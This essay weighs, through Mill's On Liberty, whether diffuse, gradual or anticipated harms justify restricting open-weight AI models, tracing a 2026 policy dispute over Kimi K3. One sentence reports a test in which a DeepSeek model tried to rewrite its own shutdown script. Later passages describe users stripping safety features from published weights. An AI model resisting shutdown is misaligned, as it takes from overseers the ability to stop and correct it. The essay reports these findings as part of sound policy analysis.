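# Diffuse, gradual and anticipated harms as grounds for restricting open-weight AI models, judged by Mill's On Liberty

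## Open-weight models and the harms in dispute

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model that anyone may download, run and modify because its developer has published its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. Governments, AI companies and researchers disagree about whether the law should restrict such publication. Some arguments for restriction concern a sudden disaster, such as an attack on a country's banks. Others concern harms that are spread thinly over many people, build up slowly or have not happened yet, and these are harder to prove and to trace to a publisher. In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill gave one of the best-known accounts of when harm to others entitles society to interfere with a person's actions, and his account bears on both kinds of argument.

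### What publication changes

A language model is a large collection of numbers. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) compares them to billions or trillions of dials that an algorithm adjusts during training until the system can predict text and eventually write it. Kimi K3, the Chinese model that set off the dispute of 2026, has 2.8 trillion of these numbers. Anyone who has the file containing a model's numbers and powerful enough hardware can run the model.

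American developers generally keep the weights of their most capable models on private servers and run the models there to answer customers' questions. When a developer publishes the weights, a hospital, for example, can download them and run the model on its own computers without sending patient records to the developer. It can also train the model further on its own documents and give copies, altered or not, to anyone else. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, a policy brief on Chinese models, uses "open" to mean this freedom to download, use and modify the weights.

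"Open-weight" is a weaker standard than "open-source". An open-source model should come with enough code and information, as well as its weights, for outsiders to study how it works, although researchers still argue about how much of the training process a developer must disclose. An open-weight release can leave the training data and the model's history unknown. The computer scientist James Landay told Krywko that organisations should therefore be cautious about models whose origins they cannot fully examine.

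A company that hosts a model can limit who uses it and how. Moonshot AI stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. In October 2026 the American company Anthropic reported that outsiders were extracting its models' abilities through mass queries, and it responded by restricting how users could edit their conversation history (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). A host can also watch for misuse, change the terms of service for everybody and close an account. The publisher of weights can do none of this to a person running a private copy.

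A downloaded model lacks many of the safeguards on a commercial service, including filters, because they run on the company's servers. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that in a test by the evaluation group Concordia AI, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of trials without the provider's filters and in 12% with them. Anyone who has the weights can also remove the safeguards that the developer trained into the model.

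Open-weight models are also harder to recall than physical products. A carmaker can call back a faulty model, and network equipment stays where it was installed. Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to "rip and replace" Chinese telecoms equipment from American networks, but crews could locate that equipment. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, pointed out that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the industry's open letter in defence of such models, agrees that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse.

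After a publisher loses control of an open-weight model, other companies may still have some. Few people own machines that can run K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, so many users will reach it through cloud companies that host it. Those companies can keep records and turn customers away, but a determined group with its own hardware escapes their control as well as the publisher's.

### Diffuse, gradual and anticipated harm

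*Diffuse harm* is harm spread over many people, so that each bears little or nobody can single out a victim. Suppose someone uses a downloaded model to write ten million junk messages and sends them in one night, and each recipient spends half a minute deleting one. Together the recipients lose more than eighty thousand hours, but none has a complaint worth taking to court. This harm is diffuse, but it is neither gradual nor anticipated, because it happened overnight and has already occurred.

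*Gradual harm* builds up over time, with no single moment at which it occurs. For example, a firm might adopt a free model for its customer service and make more of its software depend on it each month. If the developer changes the licence some years later, the firm may be unable to afford the new terms or easily switch to another model. The victim is then identifiable and the loss already exists, so the harm is neither diffuse nor anticipated. The House committees fear the same thing on a national scale. They describe Chinese open-weight models as cheap to adopt, costly to depend on and even harder to replace, and they note that some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Across a whole economy, the harm is diffuse as well as gradual, and much of it is still anticipated.

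*Anticipated harm* is harm that somebody predicts but that has not occurred when the restriction takes effect. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries that a sufficiently capable model could help attackers turn viruses into pandemic weapons quickly and with widely available materials, while defences would take years. Such an attack would not be gradual, because it would begin with the release of a virus. It would not be diffuse either, because the dead would be identifiable people, and harm that is severe for each victim is not diffuse, however many victims there are.

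Harms are diffuse or gradual because of how they fall, but anticipated because the law acts before they occur, so the same kind of harm can change status. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the House committees, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. A year earlier, a legislator could only have predicted such a breach. Legislators can now cite it as evidence, although the next breach, with the next model, is still a prediction. Publication makes drafting a law harder because nobody can recall the weights. A ban on releasing a particular model therefore has to come before the release, when any harm the model will do is still in the future.

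Some harms are diffuse, gradual and anticipated all at once. For example, machine-written propaganda might wear down trust in elections over a decade. Each citizen would be harmed slightly, no one could say exactly when the harm occurred, and a law passed today to prevent it would rest largely on a forecast.

An acute harm, by contrast, happens at a recognisable moment and hurts identifiable people. A cyberattack on a bank and the release of an engineered pathogen are both acute harms, whether they have happened or are only feared. Most of the debate in 2026 is about acute harms. The misuses Amodei names are cyberattacks and biological attacks, and the industry letter's response is mainly about cybersecurity. DeepSeek chose four areas of risk to test before publishing a model: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, loss of control over the model, and harmful manipulation such as large-scale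 persuasion. Of these, only manipulation comes close to the diffuse and gradual harms. On the American side, the main exception to the focus on acute harms is the House committees' worry about dependence.

The imbalance matters because an argument that works for a pathogen may fail for a decline in public trust. Investigators can ask who carried out a bank breach, whom it hurt and what it cost. If public information gets slightly worse over ten years, people will disagree about whether any harm occurred and how much of it came from published weights.

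### The dispute of 2026

American officials considered restricting Chinese open-weight models well before K3. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List in 2025, which would have meant that Americans needed a licence to access their models. The White House considered an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for a breach. Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation blocked both proposals.

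Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. The model was cheap. In Moonshot's own tests, it generally beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, then among the strongest American models. Independent rankings collected by Lawfare placed it first, second or third. On 20 July, Axios reported that K3 had revived the push for restrictions. Axios's sources thought procurement rules, threats of Entity List designation and public pressure on companies were more likely than an outright ban.

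Within days the administration defended open weights in general but accused Moonshot of copying Fable through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were possible. The danger of K3 itself was less clear. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) also reported that a joint British and American government evaluation, published on 23 July, found the model's cyber abilities significantly below those of other frontier models.

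The signatories of the industry letter, published on 24 July, argued that open weights serve competition, customers and security. They favoured protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", a phrase that largely excludes anticipated ones. The published copy carries 25 names, including Microsoft, Meta and NVIDIA. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) records 235 by 2 August. Google and OpenAI signed late, over the first weekend. Anthropic did not sign, and critics including the White House adviser David Sacks accused it of using safety to protect its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*.

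Amodei replied on 27 July in a statement published by Anthropic. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would not target the likely attackers, who are not legitimate American businesses. He asked instead for limits on chip sales to China, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) accused the company of wanting to ban everything that makes such models good.

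Moonshot published the weights, which Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* describes as available for anyone to download. In early August the White House settled on a voluntary scheme under which companies may submit closed models for government review before release. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the scheme's text explicitly rules out any reading that would restrict open models after release. Beijing was also undecided. President Xi Jinping had praised openness in July, but Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, noted that he also demanded "security and controllability" in the same speech.

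The evidence of acute harm grew stronger in the autumn. In September an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, a Chinese company already on the Entity List, could build complete cyber exploits on its own. The developer said its ability was comparable to that of an American model whose maker had judged it too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The bank breaches in South Korea followed. Even so, Zhou reported that by mid-October the US government had not put any laboratory on the Entity List over distillation or imposed a blanket ban.

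By early December, the pressure was mostly on the use of Chinese models and the means of building them. The House committees' report of 20 November makes twelve recommendations. They include a bar on Chinese models in federal contract work and in sensitive functions of critical infrastructure, and an American open-weight programme to compete with those models, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). New chip limits were also having an effect. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to twelve or more if it lost all its overseas computing access.

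DeepSeek, itself a publisher of open weights, introduced the most direct check on publication. On 3 December it announced that it would approve hosted services and open weights separately, and would test every model without its external filters before releasing the weights. It may release a model that reaches the level of the leading closed systems in any of the four risk areas only if its own analysis documents a margin of safety. The company relies on expert judgement rather than fixed numerical limits and has not promised to publish the full analyses, so outsiders will have trouble checking how strict the rule is.

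### Why Mill

*On Liberty*, a short book by the philosopher and economist John Stuart Mill (1806–1873), is about how much power society may rightly use over the individual. Mill was concerned with both legal penalties and the pressure of public opinion, and he thought a democratic majority could be as oppressive as a king. He argued, roughly, that society may compel people only to prevent harm to others.

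A law against publishing weights is compulsion of this kind. It threatens developers with a penalty for publishing something they made, and it keeps the model from everyone who would have used it harmlessly, including the hospital. Anyone who takes Mill's view will therefore ask the law's supporters which injury to other people it prevents, and will not accept protecting domestic companies from a cheaper rival as an answer. American lawyers also ask a narrower question, whether weights count as speech under the US Constitution. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers this unclear and argues that any licensing regime should include free-speech protections regardless. Mill's principle covers conduct as well as speech, so his question arises either way.

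Mill's principle applies most directly to a state that forbids developers within its reach to publish, or makes them ask permission first. It applies less directly to some other measures of 2026. DeepSeek coerces nobody when it holds back its own model, and a government that declines to buy a product does something milder than forbidding its publication. Washington also cannot simply order a company in Beijing to keep its weights private, which is one reason the American proposals focus on users, contractors and chips.

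## What Mill allowed and what he ruled out

In *On Liberty*, Mill defended "one very simple principle", that society may use power over an adult against his will only to prevent harm to others. The person's own good, physical or moral, is not reason enough. Others may argue or plead with him for his own sake, but they may not force him or punish him for refusing.

Mill based the principle on utility rather than natural rights. He meant utility in a broad sense, as the lasting interests of human beings as creatures who can improve. His limits on society's power therefore rest on claims about consequences, and anyone who applies them to something new, such as model weights, has to ask whether the consequences are the same.

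*J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention* distinguishes two readings of the words "to prevent harm". The narrower reading allows society to interfere only with conduct that causes harm or tends to. The broader one allows it to interfere with any conduct if doing so prevents harm, whoever causes it. Mill wrote that the law may compel people to give evidence in court, to share in the common defence and to save a life. The broader reading explains these duties more easily, because a bystander who lets a stranger drown has not, in the ordinary sense, killed him. Mill thought that people could cause evil by doing nothing, but he wanted much more caution in compelling them to prevent harm than in punishing them for doing it. Under the narrower reading, a state that restricts a publisher of weights has to show that publishing contributes to the harm. Under the broader one, it could also demand help from people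 who contribute nothing to the harm, such as a cloud company that holds useful records.

### The two maxims

In his last chapter Mill restated the doctrine as two maxims. The first is that people do not answer to society for actions that concern only their own interests. Others may only advise, instruct or avoid them. The second is that people do answer for actions "prejudicial to the interests of others", and society may punish them, by law or by social disapproval, if it thinks its protection requires this. In *Mill on Liberty*, the political theorist Riley (1998) calls the second maxim the social authority principle and treats it as the logical complement of the first.

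Philosophy Now's *One very simple principle* points out that the second maxim does not contain the word "harm". The maxim also contains nothing about the future or about damage that builds up. Popular accounts still sometimes credit it with extending the idea of harm to society as a whole and to harm that does not exist yet, and both extensions would help the case against open weights. In the maxim, society judges, punishes and is protected by the punishment. This protection gives the popular account a little support, since a society that may protect itself presumably has something to lose. But Mill elsewhere described society as the protector of all its members, so he may have meant only that society protects them.

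Mill treated the risk of harm, as well as actual harm, as a possible ground for interference. In the paragraph after the maxims, he wrote that only "damage, or probability of damage" to others' interests can justify interference. In chapter IV he said that liberty does not protect conduct that does definite damage, or carries a "definite risk of damage", to an individual or the public. In chapter I he required that the conduct be "calculated to produce evil to some one else", where "calculated" has its Victorian sense of "likely". Turner, in *The Arguments of On Liberty*, accordingly states the principle in terms of a risk of harm that the victim has not consented to.

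Mill allowed society to act on harm to the public and on harm that has not happened. The popular account attributes these ideas to his second maxim instead of the passage in chapter IV, and so omits the word "definite". The second maxim alone would let a legislator restrict anything that seemed to threaten society, whereas the chapter IV passage would require the legislator to show that the risk was definite.

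### Definite risk and constructive injury

Mill introduced the idea of definite risk to answer the objection that nobody lives in isolation. The critic says that a man who ruins himself by drink also hurts his family, uses up resources that others could have shared, and sets a bad example. If all this counts as harm to others, hardly any conduct is private.

Mill accepted that a man who harms himself may also seriously affect the people close to him and, to a lesser degree, society at large. He then asked whether the man had broken a "distinct and assignable obligation" to somebody. A man whose extravagance leaves him unable to pay his debts may deserve punishment for failing his creditors, but not for the extravagance. He would be just as guilty if he had put the money he owed them into the most prudent investment. Nobody should be punished simply for being drunk, but a soldier or a policeman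 who is drunk on duty should be.

The policeman who is drunk on duty deserves punishment even if no crime takes place that night, so a definite risk can justify punishment without leading to damage. The prosecutor doesn't have to find a victim either, because the policeman owed his duty to the public. But that duty was specific and came with a post he had accepted. Mill gave no example in this passage of definite damage to the public by someone without such a duty.

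Mill used the term "constructive injury" for the "merely contingent" injury a person causes to society when he breaks no specific duty to the public and does no "perceptible hurt to any assignable individual except himself". He thought society should put up with this inconvenience "for the sake of the greater good of human freedom". If a drinker breaks a public duty or perceptibly hurts some other identifiable person, for example, the injury is no longer constructive.

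A legislature cannot avoid this limit just by announcing a new duty. If it could, it might declare a duty to stay sober, and every drinker could then be punished like a policeman drunk on duty. Mill wrote that people must not injure those interests of others that *ought* to count as rights, whether by statute or by common understanding. The word "ought" implies that a statute can be wrong about which interests those are.

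Mill stated the limit for self-regarding conduct, meaning conduct that directly affects only the person himself. The drinker injures society through what he does to himself. Riley's example is self-indulgence that ends in complete dependence on the taxpayer. Publishing weights directly affects other people, because they download the file and use it. Mill placed even the publishing of opinions in the part of life that concerns others. If a release makes society slightly worse off in a way that nobody can trace to a victim, the injury may seem constructive, and so one that society should bear, but a publisher who wants that protection needs an argument for extending the limit beyond self-regarding conduct.

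Mill limited society's authority over private conduct partly because he thought society could bear the resulting injury for the sake of freedom. The same could be true of conduct that affects others, if the injury is as slight and uncertain and the freedom as valuable. Another of his reasons applies less well to such conduct. He believed that a majority regulating private life is as likely to be wrong as right, because it is deciding what is good for other people. He trusted the majority more on duties to others, where people judge their own interests. Citizens who fear that machine-written propaganda will mislead them are judging their own interests, so this reason for distrusting their judgment does not apply.

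A publisher could also appeal to freedom of expression. Though publishing opinions affects others, Mill thought the liberty to do it almost as important as liberty of thought and "practically inseparable from it". Riley calls expression an extraordinary case. It always carries some risk to others, for instance to their reputations, but the benefits almost always outweigh the risk, so society may treat it as if it were self-regarding. Whether weights should share this treatment depends on how much they are like opinions. Mill's main reason for free discussion was that silencing an opinion robs people of the chance to correct their errors. This reason applies much better to researchers who study weights to learn how a model works than to a hospital that runs a model on patient records and only needs a tool.

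The limit applies directly to some users. Suppose a man lets a downloaded model write all his letters and gradually forgets how to write. He becomes a less capable citizen, but he has broken no public duty and hurt nobody else. This is what Mill calls constructive injury, and a law that kept the model from the man to preserve his skills would be wrong on Mill's principles.

The Victorian Web's *Harm as the Non-Fulfilment of Desire* argues that, for Mill, conduct which others merely dislike did them no harm, so there was nothing to weigh against liberty. He did call constructive injury an injury, but one that society can bear. This suggests that his reason for tolerating it would not cover an injury too large for society to bear, although he did not say how large that would be.

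### Damage is necessary but never sufficient

Mill wrote that once conduct harms the interests of others, society has jurisdiction over it and may consider whether interfering would serve the general welfare. In chapter V he warned that although only damage to others' interests can justify interference, it does not always do so.

Mill's main example of harm that society should allow is competition. Someone who succeeds in an overcrowded profession or a competitive examination gains from other people's wasted effort and disappointment. Mill accepted that the losers are hurt, but he held that mankind does better when people pursue their aims without worrying about this kind of consequence. The losers therefore have no legal or moral right to protection from it, and society should step in only when the winner has used fraud, treachery or force.

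Philosophers disagree about whether the losers of a competition suffer harm in Mill's sense. Mark Tunick takes harm to involve the violation of a right and concludes that competitive losses are not harms. *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention* replies that Mill uses the example of competition to show that damage does not always justify interference, which it could not show if the losers had suffered no damage. Riley also counts the losses as harms, and this reading fits the text better. If competitive losses were not harms, no amount of them could justify a restriction, but if they are harms that society tolerates because competition is useful, society may judge differently where a kind of competition does more damage than good.

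An American developer that loses customers to Kimi K3 because K3 is cheaper has lost in the way Mill described, and it has no claim to a law against its rival. If a company built its model by fraud, deceiving a competitor into supplying the training material, the competitor would have a grievance. But the wrong would be the copying, whether or not the company released its weights.

Mill gave two more reasons for leaving harmful conduct alone. The person may behave better when left to his own discretion, or the attempt to control him may do more harm than it prevents. Mill also thought that people who hurt others, or show too little concern for them, without violating their rights could be punished "by opinion, though not by law". On this view, a developer who published weights without testing them could deserve public condemnation even where a law against it would go too far.

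### Trade is a social act

Mill's view of commerce gives a publisher less protection than one might expect. Anyone who sells goods to the public affects the interests of other people and of society in general, so Mill called trade "a social act" and placed it within society's jurisdiction. Governments once fixed prices and regulated manufacture on this ground. Mill thought this a mistake because goods are cheaper and better when producers are free and buyers can go elsewhere. But he wrote that free trade rests on different grounds from the principle of individual liberty, though equally solid ones. When restraints on sellers are wrong, he thought, they are wrong only because they fail to achieve their purpose. He had no objection in principle to rules against adulterated goods or rules to protect workers in dangerous jobs.

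Some restrictions on trade do raise a question of liberty. Mill's examples are the Maine Law (a ban on selling alcohol, first passed in Maine), the ban on importing opium into China, and limits on the sale of poisons. In each case the government wants to "make it impossible or difficult to obtain a particular commodity", and the person it wrongs is the buyer. Mill argued that stopping all sales of wine amounts to forbidding people to drink it.

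Riley takes this to mean that consumers have a right to use any product that has harmless uses, provided that producers can keep making more of it at a competitive cost, so that one person's purchase does not deprive another, but that nobody has a moral right to produce or sell as he pleases. Model weights easily meet the supply condition, because copying a file costs almost nothing and leaves the original in place.

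Moonshot gives its weights away, so there may be no buyer in the strict sense, but Mill's reasoning still applies because a gift to the whole public affects other people's interests as much as a sale does. Leaving aside free expression, a publisher of weights therefore has only a modest claim to liberty. The liberty of users counts for more, such as a hospital that wants to keep its records in the building or a small firm that wants to adapt a model to its trade. How much they lose from a restriction depends on what they can use instead. A firm that can do the same work through a hosted service loses little, while a hospital that is not allowed to send its records elsewhere loses a great deal. An American ban on using K3 would restrict the liberty of Americans, even though the publisher is Chinese.

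### The warning about prevention

The sale of poisons led Mill to ask how far the state may go to prevent crime. He thought it beyond dispute that a government may take precautions before anyone commits an offence. But he thought this power "far more liable to be abused" than the power to punish afterwards, because almost anything people legitimately do can be represented, "and fairly too", as making some offence easier.

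Mill concedes with the words "and fairly too" that the accusations are true. Kitchen knives, railway timetables and locked rooms do help criminals. If showing that a thing makes crime easier were enough to justify control, the state could control nearly everything using only true arguments. Glod adds in *Mill's Applications of the Harm Principle* that stopping people on the remotest chance of harm would probably do more harm than it prevented, since most of what they do is harmless or useful.

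Mill allowed prevention where the evidence pointed to a particular person or a particular thing. Anyone may stop a man who is "evidently preparing to commit a crime". If a man has been convicted of violence while drunk, a special rule, "personal to himself", may make it an offence for him to get drunk again. If people bought poison only to commit murder, the state could ban it. But poison also has useful purposes, so a ban would affect innocent buyers too, and Mill preferred to make the seller keep a register of sales. Riley says the difficulty is that the authorities do not know whether the customer plans to poison his wife or protect his garden from insects.

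A ban on releasing weights is always preventive, so Mill's warning about preventive laws applies to it fully. An open-weight model can help an attacker write malicious code, but so can programming textbooks, search engines and the closed models that companies sell by subscription. To answer Mill, supporters of a ban would have to show what sets the model apart from the many other useful things that criminals also use.

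### The temperance campaigners' "social rights"

When Mill was writing, the United Kingdom Alliance was campaigning for a British version of the Maine Law, which banned the sale of alcohol. The Alliance's secretary defended the plan in a published correspondence with the politician Lord Stanley. He said he would deplore any principle that could excuse bigotry and persecution, so he proposed that the state could legislate at its discretion on social acts, habits and relations, but not on thought, opinion or conscience. Mill replied that this left out acts that are individual rather than social, such as drinking. He accepted that selling drink is a social act, but objected that the ban would take away the drinker's liberty.

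The secretary went on to claim a right to legislate whenever another person's social act invaded his "social rights". He said the drink trade invaded three of them. It destroyed his security by constantly stirring up disorder. It violated his equality by profiting from misery that his taxes had to relieve. And it hindered his moral and intellectual development by surrounding him with dangers and demoralising the society whose help and company he had a right to. These harms were diffuse, since by his account he suffered them even if he never met a drunkard. The claim that cheap machine-written text injures every citizen by degrading public debate has the same form.

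Mill rejected the doctrine of "social rights" in some of the strongest language in the book. He wrote that it gives each of us an absolute right to perfect behaviour from everybody else, so that anyone who falls short in the smallest detail gives the rest of us a grievance for the legislature to remove. He called this principle "monstrous" and far more dangerous than any single interference with liberty, because it would justify any interference. He argued that it leaves people no freedom except perhaps to hold opinions in secret, since voicing an opinion that someone else considers noxious would invade that person's social rights. The doctrine gives all mankind "a vested interest in each other's moral, intellectual, and even physical perfection", and each claimant may define perfection for himself.

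Mill's reply is too quick to answer the secretary's whole case. Disorder and higher taxes burden other people, and Mill took at least the disorder seriously in the next chapter, where he let the state allow only people of good character to sell drink for consumption on the premises, set opening hours, and withdraw the licence of a house where breaches of the peace kept happening. His reply works best against the claim about moral and intellectual development. That claim could justify restricting almost anything, since almost any influence might weaken society in somebody's opinion. The Alliance was not persuaded. *British Prohibitionists 1853–1872* records that its newspaper barely mentioned Mill's death in 1873 and dismissed his ideas as "defective and misleading".

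Arguments for restricting open weights divide in the same way. Someone who wants a ban because easy access to chatbots will make the public lazy and credulous is repeating the secretary's complaint about a demoralised society, and Mill's answer applies in full. The argument that criminals will use the model to rob banks, and that taxpayers will have to pay for the damage, is closer to the complaints about disorder and taxes. Ridicule is not enough to answer those complaints, although the warning about prevention still applies to them.

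### Where Mill accepted aggregate harm

Directly after his attack on the Alliance, Mill accepted an argument from harm spread over many people. He thought a weekly day of rest highly beneficial and saw that it could survive only if most workers kept to it. If everybody worked on Sundays, "seven days' work would have to be given for six days' wages". Riley explains that workers who break the custom raise their own pay while pushing down the weekly rate for the rest. One man working on a Sunday does no noticeable damage, but a million doing so would destroy the custom. Mill concluded that the law might rightly suspend the larger operations of industry on one day, to guarantee each worker that the others would rest. He would not extend this to Sunday amusements, because he thought the only possible ground for banning them was religious.

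Mill went further on marriage and population. He called it "a serious offence against all who live by the remuneration of their labour" to have more than a very small number of children in a country that was overcrowded, "or threatened with being so", because the children's competition for work would lower wages. Many countries on the Continent then forbade couples to marry unless they could show they had the means to support a family. Mill wrote that such laws were within the legitimate powers of the state and did not violate liberty, though whether they were wise depended mainly on local circumstances and feelings.

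In this one case, Mill accepted a harm that was diffuse, gradual and anticipated as grounds for restricting marriage. One more large family lowers wages by an amount nobody could measure, and the loss arrives years later, when the children start looking for work. The law applies before the wedding, when no child exists, and Mill thought having many children an offence even where overcrowding was only a threat. The couple has to satisfy the authorities first, much as a developer would under a licensing scheme for weights. The passage is evidence against the claim that his principles can never justify restrictions based on such harms.

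Mill's argument about wages is an awkward foundation for a law about AI. He gave it one sentence, and he did not recommend the marriage laws but only denied that they violated liberty. He also had another ground for them, that having a child who lacks the ordinary chances of a decent existence is a crime against that child. A test of whether a couple can support a family fits this ground better than the wage argument, so it is hard to know whether lower wages alone would have been enough to justify the laws for him. Glod admits that the position may strike modern readers as bizarre for a liberal, since not every couple wants children, and attributes it partly to how little reproductive freedom people had at the time. Riley extends the reasoning to let the state force couples to use birth control. Readers who object to this may conclude that Mill gave too much weight to diffuse harm in this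 case, and that legislators should not copy him.

The passage is also hard to reconcile with the one on competition. Mill thinks a worker who loses a post to a better candidate has no complaint, but apparently thinks one whose wages fall because other people have large families does. The two passages are consistent if he thought that competition for jobs makes people in general better off and that overcrowding does not. On that reading, losers in ordinary competition go unprotected because protecting them would do more harm than good. *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention* likewise holds that Mill left competition alone as a matter of expediency, not principle.

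Mill never explained why falling wages could count when a demoralised society could not, but the cases differ in two ways. Workers of every moral and religious opinion agree that lower pay is a loss, whereas each member of the Alliance would have had to judge for himself whether society had become demoralised. Mill could also describe how the loss came about, from larger families to more workers to lower pay. Some fears about open weights resemble the wage argument in both respects. If thousands of firms come to depend on one developer's models and the developer then raises its licence fees, everyone can see what the firms have lost and how. A decline of trust in elections is a less clear case. People of all parties want honest elections, but anyone who claims that published weights are undermining them needs to explain the steps as plainly as Mill did for wages.

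### Questions for any restriction

A follower of Mill could draw a series of questions about a proposed restriction from On Liberty, though Mill never listed them himself. A law might forbid developers to publish weights without a licence, for example, on the ground that machine-written propaganda may wear down trust in elections. The law's supporters would have to answer the questions, because Mill regarded all restraint as an evil in itself. The early questions are about whether society has jurisdiction at all, and the later ones are about whether it should use it.

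1. Whom does the law protect? Voters who never touched the model qualify. Adults whom the legislature considers too gullible to use a chatbot do not.
2. What would those people lose? A voter who stays at home because a forged notice gave the wrong polling date has lost something on anyone's view. If the complaint is that political argument has become coarser than legislators would like, each of them is applying a private standard.
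3. How does publishing the weights lead to that loss, and is the risk definite? If no particular voter can be identified, the supporters should name the duty to the public that the developer breaks, and explain why the developer owed it before the legislature wrote it down.
4. Is this a loss that fair competition brings? A newspaper whose readers leave for free machine-written news has no claim against the developer. A newspaper whose name appears on forged articles has one against the forger.
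5. What would innocent users give up, and could they get something as good elsewhere?
6. Would the same reasoning justify controls on everything else that helps propagandists, including printing presses, mailing lists and closed models?
7. Would the licence do more good than harm, compared with punishing the propagandists afterwards or condemning careless developers in public?

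## The case for restriction

Few people in 2026 argued openly for a law against publishing weights, and even most AI safety organisations stayed neutral. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an Astral Codex Ten essay from the month after the industry letter, describes an opposition that nobody admits to leading.

The people who had called for limits earlier mostly feared a catastrophe. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig thought that the danger of misuse must at some point outweigh what people can learn from published weights, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Not all AI Models should be Freely Available, Argues a Legal Scholar*. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) judged that open release had done more good than harm so far, but that developers should hold back some highly capable models, at least at first. They were concerned about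 extreme risks, namely serious physical harm and the disruption of key functions of society.

In *How to Regulate Unsecured “Open-Source” AI*, Harris (2023) gave more weight to diffuse harms, such as election propaganda and scams. Harris, a former Meta employee, wanted governments to pause all new releases until removing a model's safety features no longer cost much less than training a similar model. He also wanted developers to be liable for harm to society as well as to individuals. The strongest argument from diffuse and gradual harm also has to draw on other writers, several of whom were writing about AI in general rather than published weights.

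### A decision that nobody can reverse

Harris calls a release of model weights "an irreversible imposition of risk upon society". Once a developer has published weights, nobody can recall them, and Seger and colleagues pointed out that fixes are just as hard to impose. A developer who finds a dangerous flaw can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it, and a criminal who profits from the flaw has good reason to keep the old one. Hosting sites have little more control. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes how users responded when Civitai, a popular site for sharing image and video models, banned models of real people in May 2025. They re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, another sharing site, where some stayed up for nearly five months.

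Anyone who has a copy of an open-weight model can also change it and pass it on. Meta published Llama 2 in 2023 with a 27-page guide to responsible use, and somebody soon published "Llama 2 Uncensored", a version without the safety features. One of Harris's students got it running on a laptop in 15 minutes. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, lets a user change what a model produces by training a small set of extra numbers, leaving the original weights alone. A home computer can do the training, and the resulting file is small enough to share easily. Such changes can remove safeguards and add dangerous abilities, so Seger and colleagues warned that a model that behaved safely behind a company's controls may not be safe after release.

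The harm grows with the number of users. Suppose a million people download a model and one in a thousand misuses it once a week. That makes 52,000 misuses a year, most of them perhaps too small to interest the police. A company that hosts the model might find half of the offenders and close their accounts, which would cut the total by about half, but a publisher of weights cannot cut off people who have already downloaded them.

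Harm of this kind takes time to show up in statistics, and the model spreads in the meantime. Stability AI released its first Stable Diffusion image generators between August and October 2022. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted the tools that users had since built on such models to fake pictures of real people. At the time of the count, more than two years after the release, people were still downloading Stable Diffusion 1.5, one of the first versions, over three million times a month from Hugging Face alone. A government that read the study and regretted allowing the release could have done nothing about the copies already in circulation.

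An Astral Codex Ten essay nevertheless recommends waiting, on the grounds that voters resent the burden of preparing for a disaster but react strongly after the first serious harm. Campaigners should therefore press for early action only where waiting for that harm would leave it too late to act. Criminals who use open models for hacking will cause such a harm, and governments will then act. This reasoning works much less well for gradual harms, because they may never cause an event that shocks anybody. Citizens will not stop trusting photographs overnight, for example. By the essay's own test, such harms may need earlier action than hacking does.

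A legislature also has more reason to fear permitting a harmful release than forbidding a harmless one, because it can lift a ban a year later but cannot undo a release. While the evidence is unclear, this favours holding back, and it fits the view of Seger and colleagues that a model too risky to publish today may become safe to publish once society has better defences. But lifting the ban does not make up for the year a hospital went without the model, and a delay achieves little if another developer publishes an equally capable model in the meantime. Being unable to undo a release also matters only if the release is reasonably likely to do harm, and the evidence that open weights cause harm is much better for some kinds of harm than for others.

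### Sexual deepfakes and fraud

The best-documented misuse of open weights is making sexual deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or videos of real people. Each victim is identifiable and many suffer badly, so these harms are not strictly diffuse. But they result from thousands of separate acts by people who mostly do not know each other, and in 2022 no single act would have seemed reason enough to hold back an image generator with many innocent uses.

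Hawkins and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute began with Civitai, where makers label their models with searchable tags. They found 34,439 downloadable variants tagged "Celebrity", which users had downloaded 14.9 million times by the end of 2024. Makers added almost 2,400 in December alone. The researchers then hand-labelled 15,349 of the more widely used variants of two open model families, Stable Diffusion and Flux. About 2,080 were meant to depict a real person, and 96% of those depicted women. Not all of the targets were famous. One "Celebrity" variant depicted a person with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Many makers said they had needed only about 20 pictures of the person.

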